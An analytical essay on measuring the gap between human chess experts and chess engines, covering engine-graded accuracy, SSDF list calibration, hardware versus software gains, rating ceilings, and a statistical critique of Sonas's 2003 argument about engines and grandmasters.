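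Cautious play can have this effect. In the 1984 title match between Karpov and Kasparov, the two players had a combined IPR of 2588 in the first nine games and 3002 in games 10 to 29, nearly all of which were drawn. Regan and colleagues acknowledged that their model measures how players handle their own problems but not the problems they set for the opponent. Engine grading therefore does not completely separate skill from caution, and could not fully settle whether better play caused the rise in draws after 2020.

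A simple average is even easier to distort. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) points out that a player can lower it by prolonging a drawn position. Someone who has lost 2.4 pawns over 30 moves, and then makes 30 more moves without error, halves the average from 0.08 to 0.04. The paper proposes adding up the losses instead of averaging them, which removes the incentive but penalises players whose games are long and difficult.

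One way to measure the difficulty of positions directly is to give them to a weaker engine as well. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) did this in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, using about 2,000 professional games from 2014 to 2017. An engine of roughly human strength chose a move in each position, and a far stronger engine graded both its move and the human's. They were studying how people decide, but the design would also work for comparing eras. Suppose humans lost 0.10 pawns per move in the 1980s and lose 0.08 now, while the weaker engine loses 0.12 on the old positions and 0.10 on the new ones. Then the positions have become easier by as much as the humans seem to have improved.

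Memorised openings can create a large apparent gain. Suppose a player makes 30 graded moves and loses an average of 0.08 on each. If three of those moves now come from home preparation and lose nothing, the average falls to 0.072. Applied directly, the IPR formula converts that difference into about 120 points. Skipping the first eight moves does not remove preparation that goes deeper. Regan and colleagues replied that they measure the moves on the board, wherever they came from. That standard is right for asking whether a machine is gaining on human experts in actual play, because the machine has to face their preparation too. To find out whether people have become better at finding moves, researchers would instead have to start grading each game at the first position that had never occurred before.

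Engine evaluations also assume that an engine will play both sides from then on. In the preprint *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates as level to within a tenth of a pawn. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in online games in October 2025. For each one, Park measured how far White's results differed from what the players' ratings predicted, separately in two groups of accounts with no member in common. Among positions from the same opening, a difference of one point in the first group went with a difference of 0.69 of a point in the second. If the differences were noise, those in the two groups would be unrelated.

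The typical difference was about 0.018 of a point per game, or about 13 rating points. In 71 positions it was at least 0.05, or about 35 rating points, in both groups. An expert who learned to steer games into such positions would score better, but the engine's evaluations would show no improvement. However, the players who choose a line may know it unusually well, and Park says he can't rule this out from his data. Most of the games were fast games between online players, so the size of the effect among grandmasters is unknown.

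These objections don't erase the long-run rise, since Anderssen and today's elite are hundreds of points apart. They matter far more for a closing rate, where a distortion of 50 points in ten years is as large as the human progress that the tournaments suggest. Grading works worst while machines and experts are about equally strong, because an engine must be clearly stronger than the experts to grade them reliably. Researchers can now grade the games of 2003 with today's engines, but they could not have graded them reliably at the time.

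### Keeping an old engine as an opponent

A different method works without a superior judge. Keep one engine unchanged, on the same hardware and with the same settings, and let successive generations of experts play against it. If the engine scores 50 per cent against the top ten players in one year and 40 per cent against the top ten a decade later, the inverted Elo formula gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.40 / 0.60) = −70.

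The engine's strength has not changed, so the humans have gained about 70 points against it. Rating inflation can't affect this result because the calculation doesn't use the players' ratings. The method is also most precise when the two sides are evenly matched, which is when engine grading is least reliable. Once one side wins nearly every game, the experimenters need another old engine closer to the experts' strength.

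This method requires many games. With 100 games at each date, half of them drawn, the standard error of the change is about 35 points, so a gain of 70 is only just detectable. If experts improve by 5 points a year, they gain 50 points in a decade, and detecting that would take about 200 games at each date. By Regan's count, no single version of a machine has played close to that many notable games against humans.

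The experts' gain may also come from knowing this one opponent. An old engine without any randomness will repeat a losing game move for move, so a single published win could bring its score close to zero without anyone getting better at chess. Random starting positions would prevent such copying, and hiding the engine's name would make it harder to prepare against its habits. A second old engine the experts have never seen would show how much of the gain carries over. If they gain 70 points against the familiar engine and 30 against the unseen one, about 40 of the 70 come from knowing the familiar engine.

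Even the other 30 may include tricks that work against engines in general but not against people, such as keeping the position closed. To distinguish these tricks from general skill, researchers would need to check whether the same experts' moves against human opponents also improved. Tricks do count toward the closing rate if they still work against the newest machine, but a test against an old engine can't show whether they do.

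## How fast did chess engines improve, and against whom?

Around 2000, the best chess engines were gaining about 70 rating points a year against other engines on the Swedish engine list. In bridging games against people, they gained only about 30 a year in the fifteen years to 2003. Which figure describes their progress towards human experts depends on how the Swedish list works and how its makers tied it to human ratings.

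### How the Swedish list works

SSDF's members test engines at home on their own computers. In a standard test, two programs on separate machines play 20 games with two hours for the first 40 moves. SSDF explains that testers also look for older opponents, because programmers may have tuned a new engine's openings to beat its current rivals. The same program on two kinds of hardware counts as two entries. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) lists an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 as its newest machine.

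By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. Even so, individual ratings could be quite inaccurate at first. The chess computer Mephisto Polgar entered the list in 1989 with a rating of 2057 after 94 games, but its rating had fallen to 1973 after 1,693 games. The testers also avoid matches between engines more than 400 points apart, because the results provide too little information. The list therefore compares a machine from 1984 with one from 2003 through a chain of intermediate opponents, and small errors along the chain can add up.

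### Tying the list to human ratings

SSDF set the level of its list with tournament games between computers and Swedish players. Over the years it discarded some older games because it believed people had learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. From the summer of 1991, SSDF based the level on 337 games from 1987 to 1991. It then kept the level the same for nine years because it could not arrange new games.

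In about 1995, SSDF firmly believed that a computer would earn roughly its listed rating if it played enough Swedish opponents. By August 2000, its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, had concluded that the best programs did worse against people than the list implied. He based a 100-point cut to the list's ratings on recent tournament games between computers and players with FIDE ratings. His statement appears in the third article of Sonas's series (Sonas 2003, in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*).

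Sonas counted only about 100 games used for this correction, all from 1997 to 2000. The human players' average rating was below 2400, and only two of the events included really strong players. Karlsson also had to make assumptions about hardware, because the machines in those events differed from SSDF's own. Even without these problems, 100 games give a standard error of 25 to 35 points, and the original 337 games add some error. A correction of 50 or 150 points would have been almost as defensible.

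The two sets of games are about ten years apart, so the list's ratings drifted upwards relative to human ratings by roughly 10 points a year. Karlsson offered three possible reasons without choosing between them: differences between Swedish and FIDE ratings, people learning to play against computers, and ratings spreading out in a list made up of computers.

### Seventy points a year, or thirty?

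Sonas attributed about 40 rating points a year of the engines' progress on the list to new hardware and about 30 to better software. But he did not believe that engines were gaining 70 points a year on humans.

He had measured the engines' progress against humans separately, in his second ChessBase article, using 742 games from the previous fifteen years. He calculated the engines' performance rating, the rating that would have predicted their actual score against those opponents. It rose by about 30 points a year. This average covers a longer period than the 70-point figure, and the rate varied a good deal.

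| Measure | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the Swedish list, adding back the 100-point cut | 1999–2003 | 75–80 |
| Top of the Swedish list | August 2000–November 2003 | about 60 |
| Performance against humans | 1989–2003 | about 30 |
| Performance against humans | 1995–97 to 1998–2000 | 68 |
| Performance against humans | 1998–2000 to 2001–03 | 21 |

In the late 1990s, engines gained on humans about as fast as on each other, but after that they gained on humans more slowly. Sonas thought engines had done unusually well against humans in 1998–2000, which would make the first step look too large and the second too small. Together, the two steps come to 265 points in six years, or 44 a year. On this comparison, the Swedish list overstated the engines' progress against people by about 25 points a year rather than 40.

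A performance rating measures an engine against opponents with given FIDE ratings, and the top players' ratings were rising by around 5 points a year. Subtracting that from the engines' gains of 30 and 44 points a year leaves a closing rate against the best players of about 25 points a year for the whole period and about 39 for the six years. Sonas disputed the assumption behind both figures, that results against all opponents, most of them well below the top, also describe how engines fared against the elite.

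### Separating hardware from software

Testers can measure the effect of hardware by running one program on two machines, and the effect of software by running two versions of a program on the same machine. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* includes both comparisons for the engine Arasan. Version 23.4 had a rating of 3524 on a Ryzen machine and 3439 on an older Intel one, a hardware gain of 85 points. On the Intel machine, version 23.4 was rated 202 points above version 21.2, a software gain.

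SSDF found that doubling a computer's speed added about 70 points, both in the mid-1980s and in 1995, when the programs were much stronger. An experiment with Belle, a chess machine of the late 1970s and early 1980s, suggests why the gain might be steady. Regan reports that Belle's co-creator Ken Thompson played copies of the machine against each other at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 points. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a plausible figure for programs of that period, doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 6 = 0.39 of a ply, or about 77 points.

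As Prost (2012) points out in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, this also explains why engines improved at a steady rate even though computers became exponentially faster. He describes the rise in ratings from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011, an average of about 38 points a year, as strikingly linear.

The gain per doubling eventually shrinks. Thompson and Joe Condon found diminishing returns beyond a depth of seven plies. Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, gained 303 points when the number of positions it could examine per move doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, but only 79 when it doubled from two million to four million.

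For later years, *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, tracks the highest rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The group assumed linear progress and looked for sudden jumps. It found none worth ten or more years of progress. Only one stood out, in 2008, and it was worth about four years.

In 2008 some programs on the Swedish list moved to a much faster computer just as a new engine, Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists kept the same hardware at that time but also showed a large jump, which must have come from software. The jump on the Swedish list was roughly 120 points bigger, about as much as the average program on it gained, so the extra points probably came from hardware.

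The smooth series measures engines against other engines, so it doesn't show how quickly they gained on people. Its rise has also slowed, from 60 or more points a year around 2000 to an average of 41 between July 2003, when the top engine's rating passed 2800, and May 2023, when it reached 3610.

### Old engines on new hardware

Testers can also run an old engine on a modern computer to see how much of the later progress faster hardware alone could have produced. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes such a test with Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. With eight times as much computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling. It needed 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13. All the games were fast, so the figures may differ at tournament speed.

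The experimenter divided the 189 points by the difference between the two versions and concluded that computing explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. But that difference comes from games on equal hardware, so it includes only the software's contribution. It is better to compare both contributions in doublings of computing power. Software was worth five doublings (a factor of 32) and hardware supplied three (a factor of eight), so hardware accounts for about three-eighths of the total. This is within the experimenter's range, although Sonas had put hardware's share at four-sevenths around 2000.

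The same experimenter had earlier slowed Stockfish 8, from 2016, to the speed of a 1997 home computer. Its estimated rating dropped from about 3400 to 3000, still far above any engine on the Swedish list in 1997. Regan cites a more direct test, in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast. Fifty times the speed is 5.6 doublings, a handicap of nearly 400 points if each doubling is worth 70, although it may have been worth less at those speeds. Ten years of better software had overcome that handicap.

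A test over a longer period was too one-sided to show how much modern hardware helped Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against it, with both engines running on the same modern computer. Their listed ratings were 1,129 points apart, with Rebel's rating based on a 90 MHz Pentium. Elo's formula predicts about three draws in 1,000 games at that gap, and more when Rebel has a faster machine. The lack of draws fits Berg's finding that heavy underdogs among engines do worse than the formula predicts.

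### Why progress against engines counts for less against people

Sonas suggested that search depth matters more when the opponent also searches. An engine that searches 17 plies ahead finds everything a 15-ply engine finds and more, so it has a clear advantage. A grandmaster rarely calculates that far and relies on judgement, which the extra two plies may not defeat. If so, the 40 points a year from hardware were worth less against people. To test this, researchers would have to run one program at two speeds against similar human opponents. Distinguishing a gain of 80 points from one of 40 would take about 300 games at each speed, and nobody had played nearly that many.

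Another possible cause is opening preparation. Programmers could buy their rivals' older engines, play thousands of games against them and build openings that exploited the weaknesses they found. SSDF disliked these "killer libraries" but counted the games anyway, partly because excluding them would have brought protests. Sonas thought such improvements helped less against humans. Killer libraries could explain at most the 30 points a year from software, and probably much less, since SSDF doubted that openings mattered as much as programmers thought. The old engines still run, so testers could check this by replaying the matches with the same neutral openings for both sides and seeing how much of the progress disappears.

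Ratings may also spread out in a closed pool. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that engines are too similar. They are all good at short-range tactics and weak at long-term strategy, so a small improvement in speed decides many games between them. The same improvement matters less against humans, who differ in many more ways. Tomic therefore expected the list to rate the best engines too high and the worst too low. He proposed replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between engines. With 250, a gain of 70 points shrinks to 44, which happens to match the engines' gain against humans over the six years.

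Stockfish is a clear example of this spreading. Versions 3 and 13 were 631 points apart when the developers tested the engine against its own earlier versions, but only 379 on a list with many different engines. SSDF had noticed the opposite in the mid-1990s, when the gap between the top and bottom of its list tended to shrink as it added games. A closed pool therefore does not always stretch ratings, and how much it stretches them depends on which engines are in it.

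Finally, humans were improving, but their general improvement can explain very little of the difference. Regan and colleagues found that the skill represented by a given FIDE rating changed by at most one or two points a year until 2009, so an engine that faced 2400-rated players in 1990 and again in 2003 met opponents of about the same overall skill. The remaining explanation is that players learned how to beat computers in particular. SSDF discarded its older games for this reason but did not publish a measurement of the effect, which later matches against an unchanged 1990 machine could have provided.

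All four explanations lower the gain in performance against humans, so measuring that gain isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Games between engines can help isolate the effects of openings and of spreading ratings. Measuring the other two requires games against people.

### Joining the two pools

A joint rating model puts humans and engines on one scale by adding a single number to every engine's rating. Let θ be a human's FIDE rating, φ an engine's rating on its own list, and L the link between the lists. The engine's expected score against the human is then

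E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(φ + L − θ)/400)).

Only bridging games contain information about L. Suppose that engines listed at 2600 play 100 games against humans rated 2400. If L is zero, they should score 76 points. If they score 64, the real difference is 100 points instead of 200, so L is −100. (These figures are invented, but they would have led to the same correction that Karlsson made.)

If that estimate of L is 30 points too high, every engine is rated 30 points too high relative to every human. The gap is then wrong by 30 points at every date, but the closing rate is still right, because the error cancels when one year's gap is subtracted from another's. The closing rate is wrong if the true value of L changes while the estimate stays fixed. If the true value falls by 10 points a year, a closing rate of 30 points a year looks like 40.

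A late correction creates a different error. The 100-point cut removed about a decade of drift in a single month, so the top of the published list rose by only about 50 points a year between 1999 and 2003, even though engines were gaining 75 to 80 points a year on each other.

Ratings on engine lists can also drift when the engines themselves haven't changed. A user in the forum thread *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025) complained that unchanged engines were losing points as stronger ones joined at the top. Testers can correct this drift by using old engines as a fixed reference.

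The model also assumes that one value of L works for all opponents. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, August 2003) reports signs that it did not. The strongest engines did worse than expected when they were rated more than 100 points above their opponents, and better than expected against players rated above 2600. For example, the engine Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, but its performance rating was 2740 in one and 2620 in the other, where its opponents were rated about 120 points lower on average. Each performance rating is based on ten games and has a standard error of about 100 points, so Shredder's results alone are weak evidence.

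If the pattern was real, it undercuts an argument that Sonas made three months later. He warned that the Swedish list could not show that engines would dominate grandmasters, partly because more than 80 per cent of the humans used to calibrate it were rated below 2550. If engines underperform against weaker players, calibrating on those players makes the list's engine ratings too low for games against grandmasters. His other reason, that the list had kept drifting upwards since 2000, is unaffected.

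A more flexible model would estimate a stretching factor as well as L, but the factor may depend on the range of ratings. A poster in the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020) estimated that engine ratings between 2600 and 3500 were stretched by a factor of about 1.5 compared with human ratings. The same poster thought that human ratings were more stretched than engine ratings between 1900 and 2600. With a factor of 1.5, the 810 points that the top of the Swedish list gained between 2003 and 2023 would equal 540 points against human players. New bridging games could settle this, but the last prominent match on equal terms took place in 2006.

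### What a rating of 3800 means

The current top ratings depend heavily on the list. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 led the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a volunteer testing group, with a rating of 3792. A hobby list from February (SCCT, 2026) had Stockfish 18 at 3803, three points above Stockfish 17, a difference well within the margin of error. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3829 in another shuffled variant. The engine Reckless leads the Fischer random list with 4101.

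These lists have separate constants, so Stockfish is not necessarily 264 points better at one variant than at the other. Pohl (2026), who runs another engine list, chose to fix Stockfish 17.1's rating at 3854. He calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist.

Draws also make rating differences between the top engines hard to interpret. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder reported 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 15. The newer version won 916, lost 142 and drew 1,942, for a score of 62.9 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 92 rating points. Without the draws, it won 87 per cent of the games, which would correspond to a lead of 324 points.

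For this reason, some testers count game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. When Stockfish's developers released version 15, they measured a gain of 36 points over version 14, but the new version won nine times as many pairs as it lost. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) reported a gain of 17 points after 480 games, which is compatible with 36 given the margin of error.

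Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, which would put a ceiling on ratings. Regan gives the argument in a simple form. Suppose that an engine can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, however strong. The opponent's score can't exceed 1 − d/2, so its lead can't exceed

D = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d).

The largest possible lead is 511 points if d is 10 per cent, but only 96 if d is 73 per cent, the share of draws for the top engines on SCCT's list. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling at about 4000, and a reader replied that his own extrapolation from draw rates around 2010 had given 3800. Ratings on the Fischer random list have already passed both numbers, but this refutes neither, because that list covers a different game and has its own constant.

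Near such a ceiling, engines can keep making fewer mistakes while their ratings barely rise. The gap between engines and humans is hard to measure for the opposite reason: draws would be too rare. Taken at face value, Stockfish's 3792 is 910 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882. Elo's formula predicts that Carlsen would draw about one game in 95 at that distance, and about one in 160 if the gap were 1,000 points. Over 1,000 games, he would get around eleven draws with the smaller gap and six with the larger, a difference that could easily be luck.

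## Were engines gaining on grandmasters in 2003, and could anyone have known?

Games measure the gap between computers and grandmasters best when the two sides are about level, as they were in 2003. Sonas used games from that period to argue that computers were no longer gaining on the best grandmasters. Computers then won every prominent match against them from 2004 to 2006. Those results make him look wrong, but his argument could have been reasonable given the evidence he had, so it has to be judged separately from the outcome.

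### Sonas's argument

Sonas made his case in five articles in October and November 2003, just before Kasparov played the engine X3D Fritz in New York. It has five steps:

1. In the early 1990s, top grandmasters led the best computers by about 300 points.
2. By 2003 that lead had gone. Sonas collected all the non-blitz games he could find between computers on up-to-date hardware and players rated 2700 or more, and added up the score for each event. The last seven events had all ended level, and neither side had won one for five years.
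3. Against human opponents of all strengths, computers were still improving. The 742 games in his second article for ChessBase include only computers that were among the eight best of their time. Their performance rating was 2444 in 1995–97 and 2647 in 1998–2000, and it rose by another 62 points in 2001–03.
4. The latest rise came only from games against players rated below 2550. Until mid-2001, a computer almost never finished an event against such players with four more wins than losses. In the next seven events, five different computers all did at least that well. Players rated 2550 to 2700, however, kept scoring 35 to 40 per cent against computers, as they had a few years earlier.
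5. Computers were clearly getting stronger, so the top grandmasters must have been getting stronger too.

He concluded that there was no measurable difference in how fast engines and grandmasters were improving, and that they might still be evenly matched in ten years.

The first two steps raise a problem for the conclusion. If the gap went from 300 points to zero in ten years, computers gained an average of 30 points a year on the elite, the same as on everybody else. If they gained nothing in the last five of those years, they must have gained 60 a year in the first five. Their gains would then have stopped abruptly just as they drew level. That could have happened if grandmasters learned to play against computers once they started losing to them, and Sonas thought they were learning. But the flat stretch could also be chance.

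### Seven level events in a row

Six events fit Sonas's description, if rapid games count as non-blitz. A retrospective by ChessBase (2003) covers most of them.

| Event | Games against players rated 2700+ | Computer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anand–Rebel, 1998 (excluding blitz) | 4 | 2 |
| Deep Junior at Dortmund, 2000 | 5 | 2½ |
| van Wely–Rebel, 2002 | 4 | 2 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 8 | 4 |
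| Bareev–Hiarcs, 2003 | 4 | 2 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | 6 | 3 |

The computers scored 15½ out of 31. A seventh level event would add games but leave the percentage at 50.

An unbroken run of level results is not stronger evidence than a score of 50 per cent. Sonas himself later gave a four-game match between near equals a 30 per cent chance of ending level. If each of the seven events had that chance, all seven would end level about once in 4,600 tries, even with perfectly matched sides. The run therefore needed a lot of luck, and it doesn't show that anything was keeping the two sides level.

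Some of the results could easily have been different. Van Wely and Rebel drew none of their games, and van Wely had to win the last one to tie the match. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that in the final game against Deep Junior, Kasparov gave up material for the initiative and offered a draw. Junior's operators declined, but agreed to a draw two moves later. According to The Chess Drum (2003), Kasparov might have been winning.

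### Donninger's objections

Chrilly Donninger, who had a doctorate in mathematical statistics and wrote the chess program Brutus, had already replied to an earlier article by Sonas, from August 2003. That article ranked Brutus second among all computers, at 2730–2740, after it scored 9 out of 11 in a tournament at Lippstadt, so Donninger was criticising an estimate that was favourable to his own program.

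Donninger's main complaint in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003) was that Sonas gave ratings without margins of error. Sonas had called eleven games "a pretty good sample", but the standard error of a rating based on Brutus's eleven games is around 100 points. Donninger wanted Sonas to start from the hypothesis that all the top programs were equally strong and ask whether the results ruled it out, and he expected they would not.

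A programmer needs about 6,000 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gain in a program's rating. Donninger wrote that a good new feature usually adds about ten points, and he thought 1,000 games were enough to test one. By his own estimate, a rating is still uncertain by about ten points after that many games.

This criticism applies equally to the October and November articles. Sonas reported performance ratings to the nearest point and compared them between periods, but gave no margins of error.

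Donninger also objected to the Elo curve, which underestimates how well players do against much stronger opponents. He thought this explained why engines seemed to do worse than expected as heavy favourites. This error can't explain why Sonas found no gain against players above 2550, because computers were close to them in strength and the curve works well for close matches. Against players below 2550, the error would make the computers' gains look smaller than they were, so correcting it would increase the contrast between the two groups of opponents. The error could have inflated the overall gain of 30 points a year, however, because if computers met stronger opponents in later years, their performance rating could have risen without any improvement in their play.

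Donninger's title raises another problem, which is that a player's FIDE rating may not describe their strength against computers. Sonas (2003), in *How (not) to play chess against computers*, later listed Kasparov among the attacking players who had performed at least 200 points below expectation against them. Even a constant handicap of this kind can affect the closing rate here, because the players were not all the same in both periods. Kasparov played six of the 22 games from 2002 and early 2003 in the table above, and none of the earlier nine. A 200-point handicap for him alone would shift the average gap by 55 points in the computers' favour.

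### How many games would have been enough?

The margins that Donninger asked for are easy to estimate. When two players are about equal, the slope of Elo's formula is

ln(10) / 400 × ¼ = 0.00144,

so one rating point is worth 0.00144 of a game. The standard deviation of a single game's score is ½√(1 − d), where d is the share of draws. If 36 per cent of games are drawn, that is 0.4. The average score over n games has a standard error of 0.4/√n, and dividing this by 0.00144 converts it into rating points:

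standard error = 278 / √n.

The Swedish engine list can be used to check this calculation. In the July 2003 edition, reprinted by ChessBase, the top engine, Shredder 7.04, had scored 76 per cent in 465 games and was rated 2810, with a margin of +37 and −34. At that score, one rating point changes the expected score by only 0.00105 of a game, and the calculation gives a 95 per cent margin of 35 points, close to the published figures.

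Estimating a closing rate requires two such estimates, one for each period. With n games in each period, the standard error of the change is 278 × √(2/n).

The 742 games covered five three-year periods, an average of 148 games each. Most were probably against players rated below 2550. According to Sonas, more than 80 per cent of the human players in the games used to correct the Swedish list were below that rating. If his own collection was similar, it had about 30 games per period against players above it.

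If computers were gaining 30 points a year on these stronger players, they would have gained 90 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–03. With 30 games in each period, the standard error of the change is 72 points, so the gain is only 1.25 standard errors. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect it about one time in four.

| Games in each period | Standard error of the change (points) | Chance of detecting a 90-point gain |
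|---|---|---|
| 30 | 72 | 24% |
| 60 | 51 | 43% |
| 100 | 39 | 63% |
| 150 | 32 | 80% |

A higher share of draws would make a gain slightly easier to detect. Of the 31 games against players rated at least 2700, 17 were draws, and at that rate the chance of detecting the gain with 30 games per period rises to about a third. Even if Sonas had twice as many games as this estimate suggests, he would have missed a gain of 30 points a year more often than not.

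Showing that the two sides were improving equally fast would have required far more games, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. If the rates really were equal, Sonas would have needed about 1,500 games in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they differed by less than 10 points a year, or 30 points between the two periods.

Elite players charge for their time, so nobody was likely to collect even 150 games. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) lists prize money of $145,000 for a six-game match, or about $24,000 a game. At that price, two sets of 150 games would have cost more than $7 million.

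### The split at 2550

Sonas's case depends on computers improving against weaker players but not against stronger ones. Showing this requires comparing the two gains directly. Finding a clear gain against weaker players and no clear gain against stronger ones isn't enough, because the stronger group may be too small to show a gain.

Suppose each period has 148 games, 30 of them against players above 2550. If computers gained 62 points overall but nothing against the stronger players, they gained about 78 points against the weaker ones. The standard error of the gain is about 36 points against the weaker group and 72 against the stronger one. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is therefore about 80 points, so a difference of 78 is about one standard error. Even the overall gain of 62 points is slightly less than two standard errors.

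Another weakness is that the articles give no reason for dividing the players at a rating of 2550, which roughly marked the world's top 200, rather than at 2500 or 2600. A researcher who can choose the cut-off after seeing the results will often find a group against which the computers show no improvement. Sonas could have avoided this by fitting a single model to all the games, letting the computers' rate of improvement vary gradually with the opponent's rating.

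The range of 35 to 40 per cent for the scores of players rated between 2550 and 2700 is also wide enough to hide a real change. A score of 40 per cent puts the computers 70 points ahead, and 35 per cent puts them 108 ahead. Computers could therefore gain 38 points, more than a year's progress at 30 points a year, without leaving that range. Any luck the computers had in 1998–2000 would hide still more of their progress.

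The split could still reflect a real difference between the groups. Levy, who had won the 1968 bet and later organised matches between people and computers, thought computers beat grandmasters by punishing occasional inaccuracies. If the best players make fewer of these, improving engines may gain on weaker grandmasters first. That would justify looking at the groups separately, but not assuming that the stronger group would keep up with the engines.

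### Tired players and changing conditions

The format of the events changed too. Sonas found that computers did progressively better over the course of a one-on-one match, but not over a tournament. He thought the most likely reason was that the human player became tired and discouraged while the computer did not. He also considered that players might have used up their best opening surprises early in a match.

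In *Putting his money where his stats are*, Sonas (2003) forecast Kasparov's match and estimated that Kasparov would lose 40 points to fatigue in games three and four. He estimated that the loss would have been 130 points in games five and six if the match had included them.

The four best-known matches of that length or longer (Kasparov's two against Deep Blue, Kramnik's against Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov's against Deep Junior) show a similar pattern. The computers scored a combined 3 out of 8 in the first two games, 4 out of 8 in the next two and 4½ out of 8 in games five and six. The rise from 3 to 4½ is worth about 130 points, the same as Sonas's estimate, but its standard error is about 140. The pattern within matches is therefore as hard to establish from these games as the trend between periods.

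If Sonas's estimates are right, fatigue lowers a human player's performance by an average of 20 rating points per game in a four-game match and 57 in a six-game match, but not at all in a tournament. Replacing tournaments with six-game matches would then shift the measured gap between humans and engines by 57 points, even if neither side's underlying strength changed.

Something similar happened in the elite games. In 2000 the main events with strong opposition were tournaments, at Dortmund and in the Dutch championship, but in 2002 and 2003 they were mostly matches. This confounder supports Sonas, because fatigue should have made computers look as if they were gaining, so a flat record could mean that rested grandmasters were improving faster than computers.

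Other changes helped the human players. In 1997, IBM's team could alter Deep Blue between games, and Kasparov could not study its recent play. Before the 2002 match, Kramnik's assistant received the exact program Kramnik would face. During the match, the programmers could adjust only its choice of openings. Kramnik could also adjourn long games and analyse them overnight with Fritz. These conditions would make computers seem to be losing ground. Bareev, however, saw none of Hiarcs's games before their match. There is no good way to convert such advantages into rating points, so they can't be weighed against fatigue.

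### What happened next

Sonas gave Kasparov a 48 per cent chance of beating X3D Fritz, a 30 per cent chance of drawing the match and a 22 per cent chance of losing it. He started from Kasparov's rating of 2830 and a guess of 2760 for Fritz, then subtracted 45 points for Kasparov's aggressive style and allowed for fatigue.

These adjustments don't seem to produce Sonas's odds. They put Kasparov 25 points ahead in the first two games and 15 behind in the last two, which would make the match almost even, but odds of 48 to 22 correspond to an average lead of nearly 40 points. He acknowledged that he was very unsure how to rate computers and that a different figure for Fritz would change the forecast.

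The match ended 2–2. The Chess Drum reported that Kasparov drew the first game, lost the second after a blunder, won the third by keeping the position closed and drew the fourth. The score was consistent with the forecast, but also with Fritz being somewhat stronger than Sonas thought.

In October 2004, three computers played three grandmasters in Bilbao and won 8½–3½. The grandmasters' average rating was 2681, and the score corresponds to a lead of 154 rating points over them, with a standard error of nearly 80. According to ChessBase, Fritz and Hydra each scored 3½ out of 4, with Fritz running on a laptop.

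Levy (2004), in *Bilbao Man vs Machine*, thought that the match score exaggerated the difference because the grandmasters had not prepared well. In the last round, all three grandmasters seemed to have good chances, but they scored only half a point between them. Levy still had no doubt that the computers were significantly stronger. Two grandmasters playing each other can expect their mistakes to balance out to some extent, he explained, but a computer rarely makes mistakes in return, so a player who makes excellent moves 95 per cent of the time can still lose because of the other 5 per cent.

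Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ to Hydra in June 2005. If the two sides were equal and drew 36 per cent of their games, the machine would win by at least this much in only about one match in 120. But IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes Hydra as a cluster of 64 linked machines, so part of its lead came from having far more hardware than the commercial programs of 2002 and 2003.

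In a second Bilbao match in November 2005, the computers beat three former FIDE champions 8–4. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in that match is the last known human win against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions.

A year later, Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). He drew four games and lost two. In one loss he overlooked a checkmate in one move, but in the other the computer outplayed him, so he would have lost the match even if he had drawn the game with the blunder. The Washington Times (2006) wrote that people had already accepted that machines had a clear edge.

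### Did the gain begin after 2003?

These results allow a rough test of whether computers started gaining on the elite only after Sonas wrote. The table groups the games against players rated about 2700 or more. The last row covers games against Veselin Topalov and Ponomariov in Bilbao in 2004, Adams and Ponomariov in 2005, and Kramnik in 2006. The standard errors account for the actual number of draws.

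| Period | Games | Computers' score | Computers' lead (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 9 | 4½ | 0 | 77 |
| 2002–03 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 46 |
| 2004–06 | 24 | 17½ | 172 | 52 |

Between the first two periods, the estimated closing rate is zero, as Sonas said, but its standard error is 27 points a year. The results are therefore consistent with computers gaining or losing 50 points a year relative to grandmasters.

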